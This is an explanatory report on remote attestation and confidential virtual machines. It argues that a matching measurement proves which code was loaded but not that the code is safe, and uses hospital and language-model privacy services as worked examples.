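# Why a matching measurement does not show that the measured code is trustworthy

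## What a measurement is and what a match reports

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it has loaded. The distant party compares this evidence with values it already holds to decide whether to do something it would otherwise refuse to do, such as letting a laptop onto a company network or sending patient records to a rented machine in a data centre. Remote attestation is most useful when the person relying on a computer cannot inspect it in person.

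The evidence about software consists of measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash that the machine computes from code or data when loading it. If the measurement matches the one the distant party expected, the machine loaded the expected code. The match does not show whether that code has vulnerabilities (unintended flaws that an attacker can use) or backdoors (hidden ways in that someone built on purpose).

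### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, the function that AMD's server processors use for measurements, always produces 384 bits, or 48 bytes, whether the input is a one-line script or a whole operating system. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists the properties that such a function should have. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, or two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than 384-bit strings, but finding one would take more computation than anybody has.

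An attacker therefore cannot replace the expected operating system with a doctored one by adjusting the doctored file until its hash matches. A dishonest developer also cannot prepare two programs with the same hash, one to show reviewers and one to run. But a mismatch does not indicate how serious a change is, because changing even one byte produces a completely different hash. A version that corrects a spelling mistake fails to match in the same way as one that leaks every password.

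Using a hash as a program's identity is an old idea. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) wanted a machine to be able to state which program it was running. The program's full text was far too long to use as a name, so they used its digest, or hash, which tells programs apart just as well. Because a digest means nothing to people, they added a signed certificate that ties it to the program's name. For virus control, they proposed another certificate that puts the digest in a group of trusted software. Somebody has to decide whether to issue that certificate, since computing the digest does not determine whether the program should be trusted.

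### A chain of measurements

One hash would be enough for a machine that loaded one file. Real computers start in stages, so take a toy machine with three: firmware, which runs when the power comes on; a kernel, the core of the operating system; and an application. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. The hashes go into a register inside a protected component, commonly a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software cannot write to this register directly. It can only "extend" it, an operation for which Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, give the rule: the new value is the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the toy machine computes:

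R₀ = a fixed starting value

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(firmware))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(kernel))

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(application))

Suppose an attacker replaces the kernel. The firmware hashes the replacement before running it, so R₂ is wrong, and therefore so is R₃. The malicious kernel then has full control of the machine, but it can change the register only by extending it again. To restore the expected R₃, it would need an input that, joined to the wrong R₂, hashes to the right R₃, and finding one is computationally infeasible. Measured boot records the malicious kernel but does not stop it from running. Secure boot is the mechanism that stops it, by halting the machine when a check fails, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains.

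The individual measurements can't be read from R₃, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists each one. The verifier replays the log through the formula, confirms that the result equals the register value the TPM signed, and then examines the entries one at a time.

The first code that runs has no earlier stage to hash it, so everyone who relies on the later measurements has to take that code on trust. Lacko and Švenda call it the core root of trust for measurement. Every later entry is only as reliable as the stage that recorded it. In the toy machine, the firmware recorded the kernel, but only the kernel recorded the application. If an attacker breaks into a genuine kernel after the firmware has measured it and before the application starts, that kernel can record the hash of the right application and run a different one.

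### Confidential virtual machines

Much of the current interest in attestation comes from cloud computing. A cloud provider's physical server, the host, runs many virtual machines under a supervising program called a hypervisor. The software inside each virtual machine is called a guest. Ordinarily the host can read and change everything in a guest's memory, so the customer has to trust the provider and everyone with administrator access.

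A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory the processor protects from the host. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, dates from 2020 and Intel's, TDX, from 2021, according to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026). Arm and the Chinese chipmaker Hygon have their own. In AMD's version, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead describe in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the memory controller on the chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and hardware checks catch attempts to swap, replay or remap that memory. The host can still withhold resources from the virtual machine or shut it down.

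The host still loads the guest's first contents into memory, so it should not also measure them. On AMD chips, a separate small processor on the same piece of silicon, the AMD Secure Processor, does the measuring. It goes through the initial memory one page at a time. For each page, it builds a record containing the running digest, the SHA-384 hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The hash of that record becomes the new running digest, and the final digest is the launch measurement. The same pages in another order, or at other addresses, produce a different measurement.

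Asad and his co-authors describe a common configuration in which the launch measurement covers the guest's firmware, the Linux kernel, a small temporary file system that the kernel needs while starting, the kernel's command line and the initial state of the processor. This measurement would cover the first two stages of the toy machine but not the application, which sits on a disk. To cover the application, the chain has to continue from inside the guest, where the kernel records what it loads in a virtual TPM or, on Intel machines, in runtime measurement registers. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes both methods. Even then, some inputs are not measured.

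Once the guest is running, it can request an attestation report, a signed record of about a kilobyte. The report contains the launch measurement, the versions of the processor's own firmware, settings such as whether the host may debug the guest, and 64 bytes of the guest's choosing. The Secure Processor normally signs the report with a key it derives from secrets fused into that chip at the factory, and AMD publishes a certificate for the key. Without a report, the customer cannot tell a confidential virtual machine from an ordinary one whose operator claims it is confidential. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) therefore does not count a confidential virtual machine without remote attestation as confidential computing.

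### The trusted computing base

All this machinery is meant to shrink the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the security property. Lampson and colleagues contrasted the TCB with the much larger part of a system that can misbehave without affecting security. "Trusted" here means that security depends on the code, not that the code deserves trust.

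The contents of the TCB depend on the property. If the property is that only the hospital can read its patients' records, then on an ordinary cloud server the TCB includes the hypervisor and the host's operating system. A confidential virtual machine removes those two but keeps the processor, the processor's firmware and the large body of privileged software inside the guest. Microsoft's *trusted compute base* points out that the guest operating system is inside the TCB of a confidential virtual machine, whereas SGX, an older Intel technology, can narrow the TCB to individual functions of a program. However, developers have to write the application for SGX. Confidential virtual machines run existing software unchanged, which is a large part of their appeal and also the reason their TCB contains so much code. The cloud provider often supplies some of that code, such as the guest's firmware,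 as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) warns.

The size of the TCB matters because one flaw anywhere in it can be enough to expose the records. If each component independently has a 1% chance of containing such a flaw, the chance that none does is about 90% with 10 components and about 5% with 300. These figures are invented and real flaws are not independent, but a larger TCB is still more likely to contain a flaw, and it takes more work to check. The launch measurement is 48 bytes long in both cases and does not indicate how much code it represents.

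### From challenge to decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) defines a shared vocabulary for the roles in an attestation. It is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. A reference value provider, typically the software's maker, supplies the values that the verifier compares the measurements with. An endorser, typically the chip manufacturer, vouches for the hardware. One organisation may play several of these roles.

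Say a hospital rents a confidential virtual machine and wants to send patient records to an analysis program running in it. The hospital's records server is the relying party, the virtual machine is the attester, AMD is the endorser, and the company that wrote the analysis program is the reference value provider. The hospital also runs a verifier.

To start the exchange, the records server asks the verifier to generate a nonce, an unpredictable random number, and passes it to the virtual machine. The virtual machine creates a fresh key pair in its protected memory for the encrypted connection that will carry the records. It hashes the nonce together with the public key, puts the hash into the 64 bytes it can supply, and requests a report. The Secure Processor signs the report, the virtual machine returns it, and the records server forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.

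The verifier, which should keep its own copy of AMD's root key, follows the certificates from the chip's key up to that root key and confirms that AMD has not revoked any of them. It checks the signature on the report and confirms that the processor's firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off. It then recomputes the hash of the nonce and the connection key and compares it with the 64 bytes. The hash includes the connection key because a genuine report from one machine does not protect data that goes to another. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, analyse attacks in which an adversary receives the client's data, reads it and relays it to the real service, so that the client still gets correct answers and notices nothing. Finally, the verifier checks for a match between the launch measurement and its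 reference value.

The verifier sends back its result, and the records server decides whether to trust the machine. The decision is the server's because trust, in the RFC's usage, is a choice that one party makes about another. The server applies its own policy, which might, for example, accept only machines that the hospital has rented, even if other people's machines are healthy. If the machine satisfies the policy, the server sends the records.

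### What a match reports

The meaning of a match depends largely on the reference value. In the RFC, Birkholz and colleagues define reference values as values that a verifier can compare with the contents of the evidence. They note that other documents call these "known-good values" or "golden measurements". Their only remark on those names is that they suggest a test for equality, whereas a verifier might also check for a range or for membership of a list. The definition does not require anyone to have read the software, tested it or found it good. The RFC's introduction does refer to machines in a good state, but adds "for some value of 'good'" in brackets.

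Where the value comes from depends on the software, and Imamura distinguishes three cases. If the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets the identical file, the verifier can build the program and compute the hash itself. If only the finished program is public, the verifier can still hash that. If the program is secret, the provider supplies only a hash, and a match shows that the machine is running whatever the provider hashed.

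In each case, a match means two things. After the verifier issued the nonce, hardware holding a particular key signed a record that the guest started from bytes with a particular hash, and that hash equals the reference value. The match therefore shows that those bytes were loaded on that hardware by the time it signed the record.

A signature shows only that the signer held a particular key, and the manufacturer's certificate has to link that key to a real chip. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have extracted the secret behind that key from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, which is enough to forge reports from the affected chips. The nonce shows when the report was signed, not when the measured code was loaded. Birkholz and colleagues caution that a machine may have produced the values in its evidence long before signing them. For example, a virtual machine that started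 three weeks ago can answer a challenge from ten seconds ago, and the launch measurement in its freshly signed report will describe its memory as it was three weeks ago.

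## Knowing which code is running and knowing that it is safe

Software is *known* to a verifier if the verifier can identify it, which in practice means that its hash is on a list of named programs. Software is *good* for a relying party if it behaves as that party needs. Looking up the hash shows whether a program is known, but whether it is good depends on everything it might do with the data it receives and on who is relying on it. For example, an analysis program that keeps patient records confidential but sometimes counts a patient twice is good enough for the hospital's privacy officer but not for its statisticians.

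Trust and trustworthiness differ in a similar way. Trust is the relying party's choice, whereas Birkholz and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a quality of the other system that the relying party can consider when choosing. The hospital may trust a leaky program because it has already signed the contract, or refuse a sound one because nobody there has heard of it, but neither decision changes the program. Prince, Marcinkiewicz and Watson complain that people conflate what they measure about a system with what they conclude about it. They add that many definitions of trust are about behaviour and so do not work for other attributes, such as identity. A match gives a verifier good grounds to trust a program's identity, but the verifier may still have no grounds to trust its behaviour.

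### Four cases

A program can be known or good without being both. Attestation works as intended when the program is both. In that case, the hospital's verifier recognises the analysis program, the records server sends the records, and the program keeps them private.

A program can also be well known and harmful. Security companies publish the hashes of malicious files so that others can look for them, and a ransomware file has a fixed hash just as legitimate software does. If somebody added that hash to the verifier's list of reference values, by mistake or for a bribe, a machine running the ransomware would pass every cryptographic check. A more ordinary example is a program with a serious vulnerability whose maker still publishes its hash as the current release. The verifier cannot distinguish either program from a safe one from the match alone.

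A newly patched build is often good but unknown to the verifier. The developer fixes a flaw on Monday, the hospital's supplier installs the new build on Tuesday, and the verifier rejects it until somebody adds the new hash to the list. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, saw this as one of the main practical problems with attestation. They accept that updating the list is enough if each version replaces the last. But users of ordinary software may install any subset of the available patches, so the number of possible builds grows exponentially. With 20 optional patches there are 2²⁰ subsets, or just over a million, even ignoring the order of installation. Haldar and colleagues expected that lists of approved software would always lag behind, and that some users would put off installing security patches to keep passing the check, leaving vulnerable code in use.

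The problem is milder for a confidential virtual machine that starts from one image built by one supplier. This setup is closer to the cash machines that Haldar and colleagues cite as a case where attestation is manageable. There is still a delay between a fix and its approval.

Attestation handles the last combination, unknown and bad, best. Coker, Guttman and colleagues (2008), in *Attestation*, describe a theft from the American grocery chain Hannaford Brothers, announced in March 2008. Attackers had put unauthorised code on the servers in each of the company's 300 stores. Hannaford had designed its systems not to store payment details, but this code kept the card details from every transaction and periodically sent them to a third party. The theft exposed more than 4.2 million cards and apparently went unnoticed for months. If the servers had measured their application software, and the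 intruders' code had been among the files they loaded, the measurements would not have matched.

### The gap between identity and behaviour

Haldar and colleagues traced the difficulties with attestation to a single cause. Attestation certifies exactly which executable is running, but a relying party wants assurance about how the program will behave with respect to some security policy. Any such assurance is, in their words, "taken on trust". In their example, a relying party learns that a machine is running the email program Outlook 5.1. The party wants to know whether the program obeys its policy, and infers that it does from the name and version, essentially because the vendor says so. The chain of certificates ties the vendor's claim to the vendor and to the program, but doesn't check whether the claim is true.

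They also say that attestation "says nothing about program behavior", which is a slight overstatement. A hash identifies one program, and a program's code, inputs and hardware together determine what it does. Someone who already understood the code completely could infer its behaviour from the match. But hardly anyone does, and the hash doesn't help them understand it. Haldar and colleagues proposed that a trusted language runtime should check properties of the programs it runs, although a verifier would still identify the runtime itself by its hash.

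### A ceiling on what a match can establish

The gap can be put in terms of probability. Let X be the expected code, "match" the event that the attestation succeeds, and "good" the event that the machine's code behaves as the relying party needs. After a match, either X is running or something else is, so the probability that the code is good is a weighted average over those two possibilities:

P(good | match) = P(good | X) · P(X | match) + P(good | not X) · P(not X | match)

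Strictly, the first term of this formula should be P(good | X and match), the probability that the code is good given that X is running and the check succeeded. Replacing it with P(good | X), and doing the same in the second term, assumes that someone who already knew whether X was running would learn nothing more from the match about whether the code is good. This assumption is safe for the hash itself, because the hash function processes bytes the same way whatever they do when run. It could fail slightly for other reasons. For example, an operator who takes the trouble to set up attestation may also choose software carefully, and then a match would be weak evidence of that care.

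Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital thinks X has a 0.6 probability of being good and anything running in its place has a 0.1 probability. Without attestation, it thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the machine is running X, so the probability that the running code is good is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45. If a match makes the hospital 99% sure that X is running, the probability rises to 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.595. With perfect attestation, P(X | match) is 1, and the probability is 0.6, the same as the probability that X is good.

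Better attestation cannot raise the probability that the server is safe above 0.6. A longer hash, a better-protected signing key or a fresh challenge every minute can only move P(X | match) closer to 1, and in this example it is already 1. The remaining 0.4 is doubt about X itself. Attesting more machines doesn't help either. If attestation shows that a thousand of the hospital's servers are running X, they all share any flaw in its code. There is therefore a 0.4 chance that all thousand are unsafe, not a mix of about 600 safe servers and 400 unsafe ones.

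0.6 is an upper limit only if the alternatives are worse than X. Suppose X is last month's version and the likeliest alternative is the patched build, which is good with probability 0.8. Without attestation, the probability that the machine is running good code is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.66, and requiring a match lowers that to 0.6. A strict verifier with an outdated list of approved measurements can therefore leave its owner worse off than having no verifier.

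### What identification is good for

In the first example, attestation still raised the hospital's confidence from 0.45 to 0.6 by ruling out substitutes that were probably worse. Coker and colleagues describe this kind of gain. If a machine reports that its kernel is unmodified, and the party checking it has reason to believe the report, that party can rule out any misbehaviour that would have come from a kernel already corrupted when the machine measured it. This rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet, without anyone having to understand the kernel. It doesn't rule out misbehaviour that the genuine kernel is capable of.

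Identifying the running code also lets people apply research on that code to machines in use. Suppose the hospital pays a security firm to examine the analysis program, and a favourable report raises P(good | X) from 0.6 to 0.9. Without attestation, the report describes a file on the firm's own computers, and the hospital's confidence in the rented machine rises only from 0.45 to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. With perfect attestation, it rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so the examination and attestation each add more confidence when the hospital has both.

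If the firm finds a flaw, the verifier can likewise recognise and reject machines that started from the flawed version. Coker and colleagues suggest leaving such judgements to specialists, who can keep track of the strengths and weaknesses of particular versions and use that knowledge to assess the measurements that machines send them. Few relying parties could do this themselves, because predicting an operating system's behaviour from detailed measurements takes so much expertise.

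In a blog post also called *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Bechtold wrote that the goal of attestation should be to learn whether a program behaves maliciously, not which program it is. Bechtold is right about the goal, but as long as most of what people know about software concerns particular versions, a relying party needs to know the version to use that knowledge.

### Why no general procedure can close the gap

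A match does not change P(good | X), so the verifier needs another way to judge whether the measured code is safe. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot compute, shows that no tool can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it is safe. Such a tool would have let the verifier check the measured code without relying on the vendor's assurances.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure solves this for all programs. Suppose the hospital had a leak detector that correctly determines, for any program, whether running it would ever send patient records to an outsider. The hospital could use it to solve the halting problem, as follows.

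1. Take any program Q whose halting is in question.
2. Write a new program that first runs Q, sealed off so that Q itself cannot send anything anywhere, and then, once Q has finished, emails the patient records to a stranger.
3. Give the new program to the leak detector, without running it.

If Q finishes, the new program reaches its second step and leaks, but if Q runs forever, it never gets there. We could therefore use the detector to find out whether any given Q halts. No algorithm can do this for every Q, so a perfect leak detector cannot exist.

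Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this result from leaking records to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and some of these are easy to check, such as whether the program contains the word "password" or whether its hash equals a given value. A machine can therefore check a measurement easily, but no machine can determine in general whether the measured code will leak records.

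Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, applied the same style of reasoning to malicious code. By his definition, a virus can infect other programs, meaning that it changes them so that they contain a copy of the virus, though the copy need not be exact. Suppose a procedure D could correctly determine whether any program is a virus. Cohen constructed a program that runs D on itself, then infects other programs if D classifies it as not a virus and infects nothing otherwise. D is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

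Cohen also used a similar trick to show that no procedure can decide, in general, whether two evolved versions of a program are equivalent. Suppose two programs each run the procedure to check whether they are equivalent. If the answer is yes, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If the answer is no, neither prints anything, so they are the same. A verifier that receives an unfamiliar hash from the patched build therefore has no universal method of establishing that the build behaves just like the approved one, even if it has both files.

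*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives a version of the halting argument for viruses, then warns that impossible does not mean hopeless. The proofs of these theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so it could in principle be simulated until it either stopped or repeated a state, which would show that it loops forever. Evans adds that this would take an astronomical number of steps. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible memory contents, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so the simulation is impractical.

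More importantly, the theorems apply only to procedures that must work for every program. They do not rule out proving that one particular program never leaks its data. Developers can write software in a restricted form that makes such proofs easier, or supply a proof with the program for others to check. A tool can also reject every program it cannot show to be safe, including many that are safe. Cohen noted that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. His example was a virus that writes 1234567 on the first line of each infected file, which a defender can catch by looking for that line. He added that the virus's author could then change the marker to 123456.

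Testing is weaker than proof. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) takes as its principle that tests can show that bugs or backdoors are present but never that they are absent. The proposal, from a group at Google, grades the evidence for a claim about a system from level 1, where the compiled program is public, to level 5, where a formal proof of the system's security properties is available. Outsiders can read the source code at levels 3 and 4, and at level 4 they can also rebuild the program from it. This access makes a false claim more likely to be caught, but only level 5 requires someone to have established anything about the system's behaviour.

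In practice, most large programs are hard to verify mainly because they contain so much code and proofs take so much work, and this would be true of a Linux kernel even if Rice's theorem were false. But the theorems do mean that checking a program's behaviour can't become as automatic as checking its identity by comparing two hashes. Someone has to do separate work on each program or rely on another person's claim about it.

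### How a verifier can report the two things separately

A verifier that returns only "pass" or "fail" uses one bit to report both the code's identity and whether it is approved. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed answer. It is an IETF draft, not yet a standard. Version 10 dates from May 2026, with an expiry date of 19 November.

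Under the draft, the verifier sends the relying party up to eight claims, each about a different aspect of the machine, such as its hardware, its configuration or its stored files. Each claim is one whole number between −128 and 127. Among the standard values, those from 2 to 31 are affirming, those from 32 to 95 are warnings, and those from 96 upwards mean that the verifier considers the machine untrustworthy in that respect. The claim called "executables" is about the code and related files in the machine's memory:

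| Value | What the verifier reports | Corresponding case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | It recognises and approves everything loaded, during boot and afterwards | Known, and judged good |
| 3 | It recognises and approves the executables loaded during boot | The same, for boot only |
| 32 | It recognises everything, but cannot vouch for some of it because of known bugs or vulnerabilities | Known, with some of it bad |
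| 33 | It does not recognise some of what is in memory | Unknown, whether good or bad |
| 96 | Memory contains something it has reason to reject | Usually known and bad |

With both 2 and 32, the code is genuine and the verifier can identify all of it, so a plain comparison of hashes would succeed. The verifier gives 32 instead of 2 when it knows of a problem with that code. The hardware claim works the same way, with 2 for genuine, supported hardware and 32 for genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities. The freshly patched build and the Hannaford intruders' code would both get 33, because a verifier that does not recognise a program cannot tell whether it is a legitimate update or malware.

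Voit and colleagues allow a relying party that does not know how to handle a claim to act on the claim's tier alone, which can easily lose some of this detail. Both 32 and 33 are warnings, so a hospital that looked only at the tier would treat an approved program with a newly discovered flaw the same as a program nobody had ever seen.

The word "approved" in value 2 can cover very different evaluations. Voit and colleagues describe trust as a belief about some aspect of a system, and the verifier's role as helping to make that aspect believable. They ask verifiers to publish the types of evaluation they perform, but leave the proof or specific logic behind any particular claim outside the scope of the document. The hospital's records server would receive the same 2 from a verifier whose staff spent six months examining the source code as from one that copied a list of hashes from the vendor's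 website.

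## What accepting a measurement assumes

A relying party that receives a verifier's approval still has to decide whether to act on it. Inferring from a matching measurement that it is safe to send a secret takes several steps, and cryptography supports only some of them.

Suppose a user wants to ask a language model about a psychiatric diagnosis without anyone else reading the question, including the company that runs the service. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine with a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. The user's app requests an attestation report, and the launch measurement matches the reference value. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes an existing service of this kind that summarises messages and suggests wording, using AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs.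 Its stated goal is that sharing messages with the system does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else.

After the match, the user's argument has seven steps, and each needs its own assumption:

| To conclude that... | ...the user has to assume |
|---|---|
| the machine at the other end of the connection loaded the expected code | Genuineness: the report is authentic and fresh |
| nothing else will affect how the machine treats the prompt | Coverage: the measurement includes everything that determines behaviour |
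| this is the code that somebody examined | Correspondence: the reference value belongs to the examined code |
| the code had no serious fault when it was approved | Examination: the scrutiny was enough to find the faults that matter |
| nobody has found a serious fault in it since | Currency: nothing learned since approval changes the verdict |
| the machine is still running that code | Persistence: what runs now is still what was loaded |
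| the prompt stays hidden from the people this user wants to keep out | Relevance: the properties examined are the ones this user needs, against this user's adversary |

If one of these assumptions is false, the match no longer gives the user a reason to think the prompt is safe. The prompt may still be safe, because code that nobody has examined may happen to be flawless.

The seven assumptions together can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If the user is 99% sure of six and 50% sure of the seventh, the probability that all seven hold is at most 50%. It is at least 44%, because the probability that at least one fails is at most 6 × 1% + 50% = 56%. These bounds hold however the assumptions depend on one another. If genuineness is one of the six, making it certain raises the lower bound to 45% but leaves the upper bound at 50%.

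### Genuineness

Without genuineness, the user knows nothing about the machine that will receive the prompt. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, distinguishes three attacks on genuineness. In a replay attack, an adversary presents old evidence that no longer describes the machine. In a relay attack, an adversary's machine forwards the challenge to a genuine machine and presents the answer as its own. In a diversion attack, an adversary obtains the attestation key of one machine, which can be anywhere in the world, and redirects the user's connection to that machine.

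A fresh nonce prevents replay, and tying the report to the connection prevents relay. Diversion is harder to prevent, because somebody with a stolen key can sign a report that passes the check. Sardar links these attacks to evidence that contains no unique hardware identifier, so it helps if the verifier knows which machines to expect. Meta's service, for example, keeps a logged list of authorised hosts.

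Of these assumptions, the attestation report bears most directly on genuineness, which the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on auditing AI models when both sides have secrets to protect, says users must also trust the manufacturer for the processor's lowest-level firmware, which outsiders cannot rebuild. The paper considers this unavoidable, since the report already depends on the same company's keys. It adds that every customer gets the same firmware, so a service's operator can't use it to target one victim. Users still have to believe that the manufacturer and the cloud provider have too little incentive to collude. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware vendors from its threat model, the list of attacks its design is meant to resist.

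From here on, this report assumes that genuineness holds. This assumption is generous, because SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech who had physical access to the machines could extract attestation keys by placing a device between the processor and memory.

### Coverage and persistence

Suppose the measured program reads a settings file at startup to find out where to send its logs. If the measurement doesn't include that file, whoever writes it decides where the logs go, and the logs may contain the user's prompt. The measurement still matches because every measured byte is correct, but it doesn't cover everything that determines where the logs are sent.

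AMD's launch measurement covers the virtual machine but not the GPU attached to it. In Meta's design, software inside the virtual machine requests a separate signed report from the GPU, compares it with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and shuts the virtual machine down if the check fails. The user therefore has to trust the measured code to have checked the GPU properly.

The image's designers, or a reviewer who has traced everything the image reads, can best vouch for the measurement's coverage. The attestation report helps only partly, because it contains a digest of the measured data and a few settings but no list of what the measurement left out.

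Persistence can fail even if coverage was complete at launch. An attacker might send the model server a malformed request that exploits a bug and gives the attacker control of the process. The launch measurement stays the same, even in a freshly signed report. Asking more often for evidence of the machine's current state doesn't solve this. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state can always change immediately after it produces its evidence, so freshness checks can only limit how old the evidence is.

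Nobody outside the machine can observe persistence directly. The developers of the guest software can argue for it by showing that the image blocks new code from loading, and the operator can limit the damage from a failure by restarting machines often, as Meta does. Either way, the user relies on a claim about the design or the operator's habits, and the report confirms at most that this design was the one loaded.

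### Correspondence, examination and currency

People usually review source code, but the machine measures the compiled program. If the reference value belongs to a program compiled from different source code, even an excellent review can give the user no information about the machine. Accepting a measurement therefore assumes correspondence, meaning that the measured program was compiled from the reviewed source code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) gives the example of Amazon's Nitro virtualisation system. Amazon published the findings of an outside audit, but there was no technical guarantee that the audited designs match the ones in production.

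Anyone who can rebuild the identical program from public source code can confirm that the program matches that source. Otherwise the user has to trust whoever built it. The attestation report supplies the hash of what the machine loaded, but somebody else has to connect that hash to a review. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes attestation for the services that route requests to language models, therefore counts a measurement as identifying known-good code only if it can be traced to source code that is both audited and reproducibly built.

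Knowing that someone reviewed the code is also not enough, because reviewers miss things. Only the reviewers can say how hard they looked and what they were looking for, and the attestation report does not show whether anyone examined the code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* sorts reviewers by how they get access to the code. First-party reviewers belong to the organisation that owns it, third-party reviewers receive special access, and community reviewers work from what is public. A third-party reviewer may be independent, like a regulator, or paid by the owner, like a hired consultant.

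The assumption that an approval is still current fails when somebody discovers a serious flaw after the approval and the reference value stays on the list. The software's maker and the people who track vulnerabilities are in the best position to know about such a flaw. The attestation report helps a little, because the verifier can refuse processor firmware below a chosen minimum version. But somebody still has to find out what the minimum should be, and the report doesn't include the date when anyone last reviewed it.

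### Relevance

Even if the other six assumptions hold, the user's prompt can still go directly to the person they wanted to hide it from. A review supports a claim of the form "this code keeps property P against adversary A". The user needs property P′ to hold against adversary A′. The review is relevant only if P includes P′ and A can do everything that A′ can.

*Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that uses a language model to chat with people about subjects such as health, finances and politics. The required property varies between the parties. The company that trained the model worries that somebody will copy it, while the users worry about their conversations. The company therefore checks the machine's attestation before releasing the key that decrypts the model.

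An image for this service could guard the model perfectly and also write every prompt to a log that the operator can read. Suppose the model's owner pays for a thorough review, which correctly concludes that nobody can copy the model. A match then gives the owner a good reason to send the decryption key, but it gives the user no reason to send a prompt, because nobody asked the reviewers about prompts.

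The adversary varies too. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey of confidential computing at Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that participants in some joint projects, such as drug companies pooling their data, mainly want protection from one another and treat the cloud provider as neutral. They also report that gematik, which certifies German digital health services, requires technical measures that stop infrastructure providers from profiling users or reaching the cryptographic keys.

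Eisoldt and colleagues examined five offerings from the three cloud companies and found that none let the customer verify the whole TCB. On Google's machines, for instance, customers could check the measurement of the guest's firmware only against a value supplied by Google. A drug company that regards Google as neutral might reasonably accept that value, but the value would be much weaker evidence that Google itself cannot access the company's data.

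Relevance can also fail through a feature that works as intended. To get current information, the model in Meta's service can write a web search query based on the user's prompt and send it in plaintext to Meta's infrastructure, which passes it to a search provider. The limits are 100 characters per query and five queries per prompt, so up to 500 characters derived from one prompt can leave the protected machine. Meta doesn't link the queries to the user's identity, shows them to the user, and lets the user turn web search off.

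This may be good enough for a user who mainly wants to remain anonymous, but not for one whose question itself identifies them because it names a small employer along with the diagnosis. A matching measurement would reassure both users equally.

Only the user, or someone acting for them, can say which property they need and which adversary they need protection from. A reviewer can help by stating exactly what the review covered and which adversary it assumed. The contents of the attestation report do not depend on who reads it, so it cannot help with this decision.

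### When the approver is the adversary

The most serious failure of relevance occurs when the party that approves the code is the one the user wants to keep out. The operator of a language model service normally builds the image and decides which measurements count as good. Even a conscientious operator may want logs of prompts to investigate crashes or catch abuse, and it would then approve an image that keeps such logs securely. For a user who wants to keep prompts from the operator, this approval shows only that the code meets the operator's own standards.

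The operator can also abuse its position deliberately. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe how an operator, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, could eavesdrop on one person. The operator prepares a variant of the service that silently forwards that person's input to a third party, signs the variant as a security update, and directs the person's requests to a machine running it. The hardware correctly attests the variant, and its measurement matches a value the operator has endorsed. The answers don't change, so the victim is unlikely to notice.

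Birkholz and colleagues warn that the whole process is compromised if an attacker can modify the reference values or the verifier's policies. Their warning concerns a break-in, but the operator here already sets those values as part of its job. Imamura therefore departs from the usual threat model and treats the software's developer as the adversary, who may supply forged or outdated reference values. Even honestly issued certificates can mislead, because a developer can commission many audits and show only the favourable ones. Imamura advises relying parties to specify in advance which audits they require.

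Meta builds the images for its service, and its white paper lists malicious or compromised insiders among the threats. The app accepts an image only if Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has signed a statement that the image's digest is in a log. This signature shows that Meta submitted the digest, but it is not evidence that Cloudflare read the code. Meta also promises to release the binaries to eligible researchers, though it keeps the models and their standing instructions private.

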